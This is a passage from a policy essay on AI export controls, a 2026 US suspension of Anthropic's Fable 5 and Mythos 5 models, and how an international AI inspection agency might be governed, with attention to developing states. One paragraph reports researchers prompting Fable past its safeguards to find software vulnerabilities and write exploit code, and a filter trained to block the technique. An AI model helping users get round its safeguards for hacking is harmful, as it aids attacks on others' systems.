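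Countries in the middle group could import more chips than their basic allocation. An order of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the total, and a government could double its country's allocation by signing an agreement with Washington on security. The basic allocation of 50,000 H100s could perform about 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations in two months, enough to train one very large model. Most developing countries would not have come near that allocation by 2027.

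India might have objected to the US allocation of AI chips, which ignored population and gave its 1.4 billion people the same basic number of chips as Luxembourg. An Indian semiconductor industry association expected little effect at first but worried about the later effect on large data centres. India's government took up the problem directly with the United States. When Prime Minister Modi visited Washington in February 2025, he and President Trump promised to cooperate on access to AI processors and to draw up a plan for building large American-equipped data centres in India.

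Others objected more loudly. Two European commissioners complained that the rule split the EU's single market by favouring some member states. Nvidia called the rule misguided. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers. This argument also served Microsoft's interest in building more data centres in those countries.

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and would have downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. The second objection resembles the one developing states make about the NPT. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the change more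 narrowly, as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

The United States replaced the tiers with individual deals. In November 2025, for example, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for a company in the United Arab Emirates and the same number for one in Saudi Arabia. Both countries had promised very large investments in the United States. Chad has nothing comparable to offer, so it might have done better under a published rule with a guaranteed allocation than in a bilateral negotiation, even though the rule was openly unequal.

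### The June 2026 cutoff

The January rule never limited anyone's access to chips in practice, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department interrupted access to two AI models from the American company Anthropic.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including foreign nationals employed by the company.

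Bloomberg published the letter four days later. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models, and the department counted letting a foreign national use them as an export. Harvard Law Review notes that the legal definition of a foreign national excludes lawful residents of the United States. No foreign user had a licence on 12 June, so the requirement in effect banned foreign use. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

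On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign staff and to "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the approved group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days without public access.

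The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for hacking. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, although it also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the restriction was unnecessary, but the models that matched Fable on this task included Kimi K2.7, which is made by the Chinese company Moonshot and is therefore beyond the reach of an American export control.

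The legal basis was weak. The department relied partly on a provision about military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied the requirement to foreigners from every country. The law firm Mayer Brown calls this "without precedent" and points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The government could argue that distillation lets rivals copy a model's abilities, but Harvard Law Review finds that argument hard to reconcile with the existing regulations.

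Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked what standard the department had applied, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and what would lead it to lift the requirement (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, the head of the bureau told another congressional hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Meanwhile, an American customer with staff in Canada had sued. A hospital or ministry abroad that depended on Fable had far less chance of getting an answer from Washington.

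Companies in London and Lagos lost access to Fable at the same moment, so the cutoff did not single out developing countries. American organisations, however, regained access to Mythos first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its international partners. The cutoff also affected people who used the models indirectly, through other software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for any sales system, coding tool or automated workflow that passed requests to the models.

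### How India reacted

Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament from India's ruling party, responded the next day that there was "simply no alternative to building sovereign AI capability" (IANS, *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI*, 2026). Others proposed a $5 billion annual fund or wider use of open-source models (Stan, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, 2026). The government reportedly asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy. The next phase of the national mission was to include more data centres in India, according to Kumar.

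Indian officials also went to Washington to seek a promise of continued access to technology. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's technology ministry, raised the issue at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to build AI supply chains without China. Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, quotes him as saying that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". Krishnan called this "an understanding" and said the Americans were considering reviewing models before release.

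As Krishnan described it, the promise covers models that India already has, not those that Washington withholds from the start. Withholding models may well become more common than cutting off access. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI in the same month to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A foreign customer who never had access to a model cannot complain of being cut off. Smaller countries don't have India's assurance, whatever its value to India.

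### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, without an account that someone else can close, and no government can recall the copies. The January 2025 rule restricted the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted published weights.

Running such a model takes far less hardware than training it. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. The sixteen H100s that the Scher draft would leave unmonitored have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. A university could therefore run the model for its own staff, although serving a whole country would take many more chips. This makes open weights the cheapest protection a developing state has against a cutoff, and helps explain why Lesotho recommended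 open models at the Global Dialogue.

Open weights offer limited protection because a downloaded model doesn't improve, so a country that relies on them needs somebody to keep publishing new models. The best open models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed ones. Those companies could stop publishing for commercial reasons, or because the Chinese government tells them to.

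Open weights are also the largest gap in any attempt to control AI by restricting supply. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can monitor what they do with the model. A nonproliferation regime would have to stop developers from publishing models its members considered dangerous, or its controls on hosted models would achieve little. Supporters of such a ban have a serious case if a model could help people make biological weapons. But the ban would leave developing states dependent on hosted services that a foreign government could cut off, so they would have reason to ask for guaranteed access in exchange for accepting it.

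### The peaceful-uses resolutions

Developing states have a UN text to cite against export restrictions, although China wrote it. The General Assembly adopted resolution 76/234, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, in December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions (UN General Assembly voting record, 2021). The resolution expresses concern about "undue restrictions" on exports of materials, equipment and technology to developing countries for peaceful purposes, and urges states not to keep restrictions that conflict with their obligations.

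The Assembly adopted successor resolutions under the same title in 2022, 2024 and 2026. The 2021 and 2022 texts called for the groups that coordinate export controls, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to be open to all states and to impose "no restrictions" on technology that developing countries need. The 2024 draft called only for "no undue restrictions" and for groups that are "inclusive, in line with their respective mandates". But it criticized governments acting alone more strongly, adding a reference to "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law".

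None of the texts from 2021 to 2024 mentions AI. They refer to the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and express concern that controls meant to stop those weapons also block ordinary trade. The phrase "equipment and technology" is broad enough to include AI chips, but governments did not take a position on AI by voting for these texts.

China has since made the connection itself. When the Assembly adopted the fourth resolution in December 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited the rapid development of AI and the widening gap between North and South, and condemned the abuse of export controls as a "technological iron curtain", according to Yicai's *中国提交的决议再获高票通过* (2026). A month earlier, his colleague Mao Ning had described the text as protecting developing countries' right to the peaceful use of technology, without mentioning AI, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持*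 (2026). China has its own interest in the matter, since American chip controls are aimed mainly at China, and it has itself restricted exports of rare earths that other countries' industries need.

Support for the resolution grew from 78 votes in 2021 to 102 in the Assembly's disarmament committee in November 2024, with 53 against and 25 abstaining. Pakistan, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa voted in favour. The committee had first voted 87 to 53, with 22 abstentions, to keep the paragraph about undue restrictions and unilateral measures. India voted against the paragraph and abstained on the resolution. Brazil abstained on the paragraph but supported the resolution, while Argentina and Türkiye opposed both.

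India's vote is surprising because the country spent decades complaining about technology denial. One likely reason for the vote is that India has joined three of the four main export control groups since 2016, and China has blocked its entry to the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Argentina and Türkiye belong to all four. Membership does not fully explain the votes, since South Africa belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and voted in favour. But India's position on export controls depends on who imposes them and who criticises them. If an AI control group offered India membership, India might be easier to win over than its speeches about each nation's right to build models suggest.

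### Whether a treaty would restrain the suppliers

Supporters of an AI treaty can reply that all these cases show one government acting alone. No treaty required the United States to sort countries into tiers or cut off Fable, and without a treaty it can do either again. An agreement could require suppliers to publish their criteria, apply them to every country, give notice before ending a service and submit to outside review. The peaceful-uses resolutions also support this approach, preferring "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements" to controls by a few states. The questions from the four members of Congress could serve as a first draft of the obligations.

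Trade law gives some reason to doubt that an AI treaty would stop suppliers from restricting exports. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules forbid most quantitative limits on exports, but they let a member take action that it considers necessary for its essential security. When China brought a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that national security issues are not suited to WTO dispute settlement. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019. Because an AI treaty would be entirely about security, suppliers would insist on a security exception at least as wide.

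Developing states also stand to lose from a multilateral regime, because a treaty obligation to withhold chips would be much harder to drop than national controls. The January 2025 rule lasted four months and the controls on Fable less than three weeks, partly because American companies were losing sales and customers. The NPT gave nuclear suppliers a lasting legal basis for their restrictions, and the Scher draft would do the same for controls on AI chips.

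A nonproliferation-style agreement would bring China into the same system of controls as the United States. At present, a country that Washington refuses can try Huawei's chips or a Chinese open model, and American companies use that threat to argue for looser rules at home. If both suppliers agreed on what to withhold, buyers would lose that alternative. This is the agreement's safety purpose, since controls achieve little if a buyer can evade them by changing supplier. But a government in Nairobi or Jakarta would face a single seller, as buyers of enrichment technology did once Washington and Moscow had joined the same suppliers' group.

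A treaty that restricted sales without also limiting suppliers' freedom to refuse them would legitimise the controls that developing states complain about. A treaty could instead oblige suppliers to approve orders below a stated size, as the January 2025 rule did for small purchases, and to keep existing services running while a dispute is under review. A guaranteed number of chips would be easier to check than Article IV's promise of "the fullest possible exchange".

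## Who would inspect, enforce and vote

A treaty that caps AI training or guarantees access to chips needs someone to check whether states comply and someone to act when they don't. In the IAEA system, inspectors gather evidence, the Director General reports it, a Board of 35 states judges compliance, and the UN Security Council can punish violations. An AI agency built the same way would give developing states a fair amount of power over judging compliance but very little over punishment.

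### How a suspected violation moves through the IAEA

Nuclear inspections start with a government's declaration of its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors check the declaration, and the agency's Statute gives them access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material, and to anyone whose job involves it. Government officials may accompany the inspectors but must not delay them. Safeguards agreements under the NPT are narrower and limit routine visits to agreed points in each plant.

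The first hint of cheating often comes from outside the inspection agency. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and the IAEA relied partly on American satellite photographs when it confronted North Korea in 1993. Few developing states have the satellites or spies to start such a case against another country.

Inspectors must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. Each Board member has one vote, and a simple majority of those present and voting decides. If the Board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it must tell the state to remedy the breach and must report the matter to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. With Iran, the process took years. In September 2005 the Board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, that Iran had not complied. In February 2006 it voted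 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Both times, India voted with the majority and South Africa abstained.

The duty to report applies only once the Board has found non-compliance, and the Board has considerable discretion over that finding. In 2004, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without telling the agency. The Board expressed serious concern but took no further action. Treating South Korea differently from Iran is defensible, because South Korea's experiments were tiny, while Iran had hidden a whole programme for nearly two decades. But a state that disagrees with the Board's finding cannot appeal elsewhere. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the state must have "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board, and most disputes can go to arbitration, but not those over the Board's findings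 on whether material may have gone to weapons.

The Board's own penalties are weak, especially against strong states. It can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for equipment back, which hurts only a state that receives assistance. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, can suspend a persistent offender by a two-thirds majority, but only if the Board recommends it. Heavier penalties are up to the Security Council. Its sanctions bind all UN members, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto them. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, but Russia and China vetoed new sanctions on North Korea in May 2022.

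An AI agency with the same procedure would distribute duties and powers roughly like this:

| Stage | Who bears the duty | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | States with large data centres, and the companies that run them | Whoever sets the threshold for declaring |
| First suspicion | Chipmakers and cloud companies, which would have to keep records of sales and use | Governments with intelligence services, or with those companies on their territory |
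| Inspection | Data-centre operators and their host governments | The agency's inspectors |
| Finding | The accused state, which has to explain itself | A majority of the Board |
| Agency penalties | States that depend on the agency for compute or access to models | The Board |
| Sanctions | Every UN member, which has to apply them | The Security Council, subject to five vetoes |

The nuclear model transfers worst at the last stage, enforcement by the UN Security Council. None of the states that the NPT bars from having nuclear weapons has a veto, so the Council can in principle act against any of them. An AI treaty would also have to bind the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power. Either could veto sanctions against itself or an ally, but India and Brazil have no veto. The Council could therefore end up enforcing a cap that formally applied to every state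 only against those with neither a veto nor an ally that has one.

The IAEA Statute makes competence the "paramount consideration" in hiring and also requires "due regard" to a wide geographical spread. People who can recognise a disguised training run mostly work for AI companies in a handful of countries, so an agency that hired on competence alone would draw its inspectors from the states it inspected most.

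### Who sits on the Board

The Board's 35 seats follow from two rules in the Statute, which doesn't contain the number itself. Under the first rule, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including uranium production. If any of eight world areas has no member among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that area. This adds one member each from Latin America, Africa, and South-East Asia and the Pacific, for a total of 13 designated members.

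Under the second rule, the General Conference elects 22 members for two years. Five come from Latin America, four each from Western Europe and Africa, three from Eastern Europe, two from the Middle East and South Asia, and one each from South-East Asia and the Pacific and from the Far East. The areas in Africa, Asia and the Pacific share the remaining two seats. An elected member must step down after its term, while a designated member can be designated again every year.

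Developing states have a much stronger position on the Board than on the Security Council. If they won every elected seat open to them, they would have 15. India and the designated members from Latin America and Africa would bring the total to 18 of 35, a bare majority even without China. They usually fall a little short because countries such as South Korea take some of those seats. Developing states also don't act as a bloc, as the Iran votes show.

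Developing states have objected to how states got the designated seats on the IAEA's Board and how long they keep them. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, reconstructs the argument from the agency's archives. Twelve countries, including India and Brazil, settled the draft Statute in Washington in 1956. India's delegate warned that if a few industrialised countries dominated the Board, they would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Burma feared a "monopoly". Egypt thought countries should have to prove their claims to be advanced.

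The rule survived, and India and Brazil took designated seats on the first Board as the most advanced states in their areas. South Africa, then under apartheid, took the seat for Africa and the Middle East. By 1969 even the United States was calling the designated states "11 de facto permanent members".

Winning more elected seats has been slow. African governments believed that the drafters had promised their area a second seat, but the promise was unwritten, and in 1957 their second candidate, Morocco, lost. In 1961 the General Conference voted to enlarge the Board for their benefit but elected no African country at that session. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote, which a few members called "second-class membership".

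A bigger expansion took effect in 1973. Four years later African and Asian members were asking for more seats, since Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members but only 15 per cent of the seats. They were still asking in 1984, when the Board agreed to create a designated seat for China "unanimously and even without any discussion", according to the record quoted by Mayhew. An amendment that the General Conference adopted in 1999 would raise the total to 43 seats, but it needs ratification by two-thirds of the members and has not yet come into force. The share of members on the Board has fallen from 38 per cent in 1957 (23 of 60) to under 20 per cent now (35 of about 180).

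### A "most advanced" rule for AI

Suppose an AI agency copied the formula and its ten most advanced members were the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, China, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates. These states come from four of the eight areas, so the board would have to add one from each of the other four, perhaps Brazil, South Africa, Singapore and Russia. The 14 designated seats and 22 elected ones would make a board of 36.

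Five of the 14 (India, the Emirates, Brazil, South Africa and Singapore) belong to the G77. They would have near-permanent seats, while Kenya, Colombia and Indonesia would have to wait their turn. So a rule that seems to favour rich countries would also raise a few developing states above the rest, namely those with the most weight in the negotiation. India attacked the formula in 1956 and has sat on the Board ever since. The same could happen with AI.

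"Most advanced" also needs a measure, and the IAEA never found one that everybody accepted. In 1988 a working group tried apportioning seats separately by the number of states in each area, population, nuclear power, research capability, uranium production and financial contributions. Mayhew quotes its conclusion that relying on any one of them was an exercise in "futility". In the 1990s an expert group found fair support for a list of criteria but could not agree on how much each should count.

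Deciding which states qualify would be harder for AI. If the measure were frontier models, the United States and China would qualify, but states would disagree about who else did. Measuring chip production would favour South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan, which is not a UN member and which China would try to exclude. Counting users would help India.

Since the outgoing board makes the designations, its members would settle such arguments politically. In 1977 the IAEA Board replaced South Africa with Egypt as Africa's most advanced member, although South Africa had the more developed nuclear industry. Most people would now approve of that decision, but it was not made on technical grounds.

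### What 128 arms-control agreements can show

The IAEA's defects might be particular to it, but a database of 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021, kept by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), allows a wider comparison. A team at a 2026 hackathon on AI safety in the global South coded all of them for access (the authority to see and inspect), burden (the weight of reporting and compliance) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding). Access and burden rose almost together, but recourse did not rise in step with either. Bilateral agreements had more inspection and heavier duties, while multilateral ones had more consultation and weaker inspection.

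One member of the team wrote in an online forum that the results were a warning for AI. A universal agency might give most states a seat and a complaints procedure, while the few states with the compute kept the real power to inspect and to decide what counts as compliance.

The warning is plausible, but the coding supports it less than it seems to. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used the same database in *Who Watches?* and found that only 31 of the 128 agreements have any verified compliance, so most of the sample has little inspection to measure. Inspectors also need declarations to check, so more access nearly always means more reporting. Access and burden would therefore rise together even if every treaty treated its parties equally.

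A larger problem is that the coding records whether a mechanism exists but not which states it applies to. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, Washington and Moscow inspected each other. Such a treaty should score high on both access and burden even though neither side was subordinate. The NPT, which the team regards as one of the most lopsided bargains of the last century, looks almost mild under this coding, as the forum post concedes. Recourse is also ambiguous, because a superpower can retaliate by turning away the other side's inspectors and so has little need of an appeals procedure. The lack of one can therefore indicate strength as well as weakness.

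The post also gives the direction of these patterns but not their size, and reports no check on whether a second person would have coded the treaties the same way. It is a reasonable first pass by people working under time pressure. The exemption in the standard safeguards agreement is better evidence for the point about recourse, because it shows exactly which decisions a state may challenge.

Other teams working from the same data in April 2026 support part of this account. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, found that nearly 40 per cent of the agreements have no oversight of any kind. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the 31 verified agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how far inspectors can go and whether a state can refuse them. START I scored 59 and the Biological Weapons Convention,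 which has no inspectors, scored 19. Agreements among many states scored lower even when the weapons were equally dangerous. The scores depend on weights the team chose, but the 40-point gap between the two treaties would probably remain under most other weights.

A universal AI agency might well have weaker inspectors than a deal between the US and China, but developing states would still have reason to prefer it. Chennery and colleagues found that in two-party agreements, the parties themselves carry out 58 of the 61 verification mechanisms. In agreements among many states, a treaty body or outside organisation carries out nearly half. Across the whole sample, such bodies are also responsible for nine of the 13 provisions for challenge inspections, which are visits requested on suspicion of cheating. Kenya could not send its own inspectors to a data centre in Virginia, so without an agency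 it would have to rely on what American and Chinese inspectors reported, as it would under the separate US and Chinese verification in the Scher draft.

Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories by governments and laying the groundwork for an international inspectorate over the longer term. This is probably the quickest way to get any inspection, but a few governments would decide what counts as a violation before the others joined.

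### Rules that others have written

Kayikwamba Wagner, the Congolese foreign minister, objected to that order of events at the Security Council in September 2026. She rejected the role of "mere users" and said that poorer countries should not just be handed rules they had too little part in writing, Dunya News reports.

The IAEA's original Statute reserved some rotating seats for uranium producers and named Belgium among them. Belgium's delegate had called representation "a right accruing to them as producers", according to Mayhew. Much of Belgium's uranium came from mines in the Congo, then its colony. By the same reasoning, cobalt would now give Congo a claim to a seat in its own name.

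Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, stated the demand most precisely when she called for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix). She was asking for a say in writing the rules, which is more than an invitation to sign them but less than a veto.

Eighty-six states attended the IAEA's founding conference in New York in September 1956, and any of them could propose changes to the draft statute. But the twelve drafters and their allies were reluctant to disturb what they called a "delicate balance". The Philippines proposed making three of the Board's designated seats elected, but did not press for a vote. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria asked for two guaranteed seats for Africa and the Middle East. By South Africa's later account, the vote on this was tied, so the proposal failed. The conference left the Board's composition unchanged.

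Governments are now writing AI rules in several groups smaller than the UN. In September, Japan pointed the Assembly to the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a code of conduct that it launched with other governments. Britain hopes its G20 presidency in 2027 will produce a single set of global principles, and the Finnish-Norwegian appeal started with 22 leaders. The G20 is not exclusively Western, since India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union all belong to it. But Barbados does not, and small states like it would see many of these texts only once they were finished.

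Guterres told the Security Council that the UN's AI bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, provide "every country a seat at the table" (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025, machine transcript). But neither body can inspect anything, and the Security Council, which can compel states, has only 15 members.

This is why Brazil has been wary of the Council. When Britain convened the Council's first debate on AI in July 2023, Brazil, then an elected member, cautioned against treating AI mainly as a security matter. It preferred the General Assembly, where every state sits. The worry is well founded, because the Council can impose obligations on every country without negotiating a treaty if it decides that something threatens international peace. It did so in 2004 with resolution 1540, which requires all states to have export controls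 and other laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. India and Pakistan complained at the time that the Council was acting as a legislature. A resolution on dangerous AI models could do the same, and the permanent members could make sure it suited them.

Other governments without a veto see more use in the Council. At the resumed session of the 2025 debate, according to the United Nations transcript, Guatemala suggested that the Council consider red lines for AI that recursively improves itself, replicates itself or helps people make weapons of mass destruction. Singapore did not rule out having the Council coordinate responses to an AI incident that threatened peace. A small country that cannot restrain others may still be better off with a Council that acts only when its permanent members agree than with no restraint.

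### How far the replies go

Defenders of an AI inspectorate can argue that it would reverse the imbalance in NPT inspections, because AI inspectors would go where the chips are. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin School, describes a workable scheme that relies on special verification hardware in data centres and on a jointly verified data centre for sensitive computations. Most inspections under such a scheme would take place in the United States and China. According to the report, checking AI in small mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political obstacles.

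An AI agency could largely answer the complaint about burden by suspending most inspection duties for countries with few chips. The IAEA already does this for states with very little nuclear material, under its small quantities protocol. Countries that host foreign companies would be harder to deal with. Brazil, for example, would have to let inspectors into a building whose contents belonged to an American developer, and would then be responsible for whatever they found.

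The reply does much less to address concerns about power. A state with no data centres has little to fear from inspectors, but it needs to know whether they report honestly on other states.

Secrecy is a better argument for involving few governments. An inspector who learns how a frontier model works has information that companies and governments would pay a great deal for, and if the model is dangerous, a leak could defeat the purpose of the treaty. Showing every inspection report to 36 governments would be reckless. The IAEA's Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets. An AI board could likewise receive conclusions without the underlying data, but its members would then have to trust the inspectors, so where the inspectors came from would matter even more.

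Universal bodies are also slow. The IAEA's members took 22 years to agree on the 1999 amendment, and 27 years later too few have ratified it for it to take effect. At that pace, an AI treaty would be obsolete before anybody could revise it. But small states often don't cause the delay. Tefera and colleagues point out that major powers blocked inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 and now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons.

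They recommend bypassing the blockage, as a coalition of states did with cluster munitions in 2007. The coalition agreed on the goal in advance, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and brought in civil society groups. By their count, the resulting treaty has 111 signatories, not including the United States, Russia or China.

Tefera and colleagues are writing about autonomous weapons, and the method would work badly for a cap on AI training. Any voting rule has to account for the concentration of frontier AI in the United States and China. Developing states could agree on a fair treaty among themselves quite quickly, but it would cover almost no frontier AI, while the United States and China could cover nearly all of it in a treaty without them.

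### Voting rules that divide the power

Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can tighten controls on ozone-depleting chemicals by a two-thirds vote, which must include a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones. An AI agency could similarly require a majority of all members and a majority of those with large amounts of compute. Neither group could then impose a new threshold on the other, and neither the United States nor China could block one alone. The rule suits changes to the treaty better than findings against a member, because states with a lot of compute might protect each other.

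The Chemical Weapons Convention has a more radical rule for inspections. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any other, and the executive council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. If a 36-member AI board adopted this rule, Barbados could have inspectors sent to a data centre in Virginia unless 27 members voted against it. No government has used the convention's procedure, partly because a failed accusation would be embarrassing, so its value as a deterrent is hard to judge. The United States and China would want limits on frivolous requests.

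That convention's council also shows how to reserve seats for states with large industries without ranking them globally. All 41 seats are allocated by region, and each region reserves some of its seats, 16 in total, for its members with the largest chemical industries. An African state therefore competes only with other African states for such a seat.

A technical panel could decide whether a violation had taken place, and its decision would stand unless two-thirds of the board rejected it. An accused government could then no longer avoid a finding by getting friendly states to abstain. To address the complaint about recourse, the accused state should be able to appeal to independent arbitrators, which IAEA members cannot do on the most important question.

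None of these rules affects the Security Council's veto. A treaty could make the veto less important by including penalties that need no Council vote, such as an automatic halt to chip exports. A halt would hurt countries that import their chips the most. It could inconvenience even the United States, which depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, but only if those suppliers were willing to defy Washington.

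The size of the board is easier to get right. In 1982 Spain proposed that the IAEA calculate seats by dividing the total membership by an agreed number, so that the Board would grow as states joined. Mayhew records that the United States later objected to a Board of 44, partly because consensus would be harder to reach, and that the formula was not adopted. By then the states in every area had seats to protect. Negotiators of an AI treaty could include such a formula from the start, before any state has a seat to lose.

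## The demand for capacity building and money

A government gains little from a vote on an agency's board if its officials cannot judge what the inspectors tell them. Developing states want help building that expertise and acquiring the computing power, data and institutions they need to use AI at home. At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, the G77 listed capacity building first among its practical proposals and finance second.

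### The G77's four areas

The G77 wanted capacity building to become "a permanent pillar of international cooperation" and to go beyond "isolated training activities". A short course achieves little if the officials who take it soon change jobs. The bloc asked for lasting support for universities, research centres, regulators and public administrations, along with technology transfer and fair access to data. Regulators matter most for a safety treaty because they would have to apply it at home.

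The G77 asked governments to put "innovative voluntary financing options" into practice. The phrase comes from the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on digital technology in which UN member states asked the Secretary-General to develop such options, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. By repeating it, the G77 accepted that rich countries would not be obliged to contribute. Developing members of the IAEA have complained for decades about a similar arrangement, in which compulsory dues pay for inspections and voluntary contributions pay for most technical cooperation projects. An AI agency funded this way would have a secure budget for inspectors, but its training budget would depend on donations.

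The concession was probably realistic, since governments had agreed the compact by consensus and few donors would have accepted compulsory payments. The G77 could still ask for such payments in negotiations on a binding treaty, when it could offer its members' signatures in return.

The bloc also wanted the Dialogue to lead to projects. In April 2026 the G77 had asked the organisers whether governments and companies would be able to meet there and make pledges. Its last request was for coherence across the UN, where the development programme, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union all run their own AI schemes. The Scientific Panel would supply evidence, governments would set the direction, and UN agencies would turn both into practical help. Duplication is a burden for small governments. In its April statement, the G77 also asked the organisers not to hold sessions at the same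 time, because many of its delegations are too small to attend two at once.

Developing states can cite General Assembly resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity building, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024. China drafted it, more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. It urges richer countries to help close the gap in AI, but it is not binding and sets no funding amount or deadline. The Assembly had also adopted a US-drafted resolution on safe and trustworthy AI by consensus that March. Governments thus endorsed both safety and capacity building, but did not make either conditional on the other.

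### The fund that Guterres proposed

Guterres responded to the compact's request in July 2025 with a report to the Assembly, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He proposed a Global Fund for AI, an idea from his High-level Advisory Body, with initial funding of $1 billion to $3 billion.

The report sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few experts and usually no national AI strategy. Tier 4 countries can train large models. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no AI strategy. The fund would mainly help countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. Each would get a "minimum irreducible" capacity, consisting of some computing power, local data, trained people, existing models to adapt,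 and a strategy.

Countries in higher tiers would rely more on development banks and private investors, so India and Brazil would get little from the fund, although the G77 wants help for its members to build and scale their own AI. The fund's modest aim makes it compatible with strict limits on frontier AI. Helping Chad adapt an open model to advise farmers would not create another frontier developer, so a government that supported the Scher draft could also pay into the fund.

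Governments and foundations would provide the core money, and development banks could add loans. Guterres also suggested that large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $1 billion a year would require $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate, or $2 trillion at the higher rate. His model is the airline ticket charge that helps fund Unitaid, a global health agency. The charge has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. France and other participating countries impose it by law, but technology companies could stop donating at any time.

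Vaccine bonds, another of Guterres's examples, better address the worry about unpredictable money. Governments voluntarily sign legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds to investors against those pledges, so the money is available at once. He also proposed debt swaps, in which a creditor cancels part of a country's debt and the country spends the same amount on AI capacity.

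A steering committee that includes donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would run the fund. Independent technical panels would assess projects, and some grants would depend on results. The report does not specify the recipients' share of the votes, which matters as much here as on an inspection board. It cites the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as a model. There, a contested decision needs the support of two-thirds of the donor group and two-thirds of the group that includes recipient governments, so neither group can overrule the other.

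### What existed by late 2026

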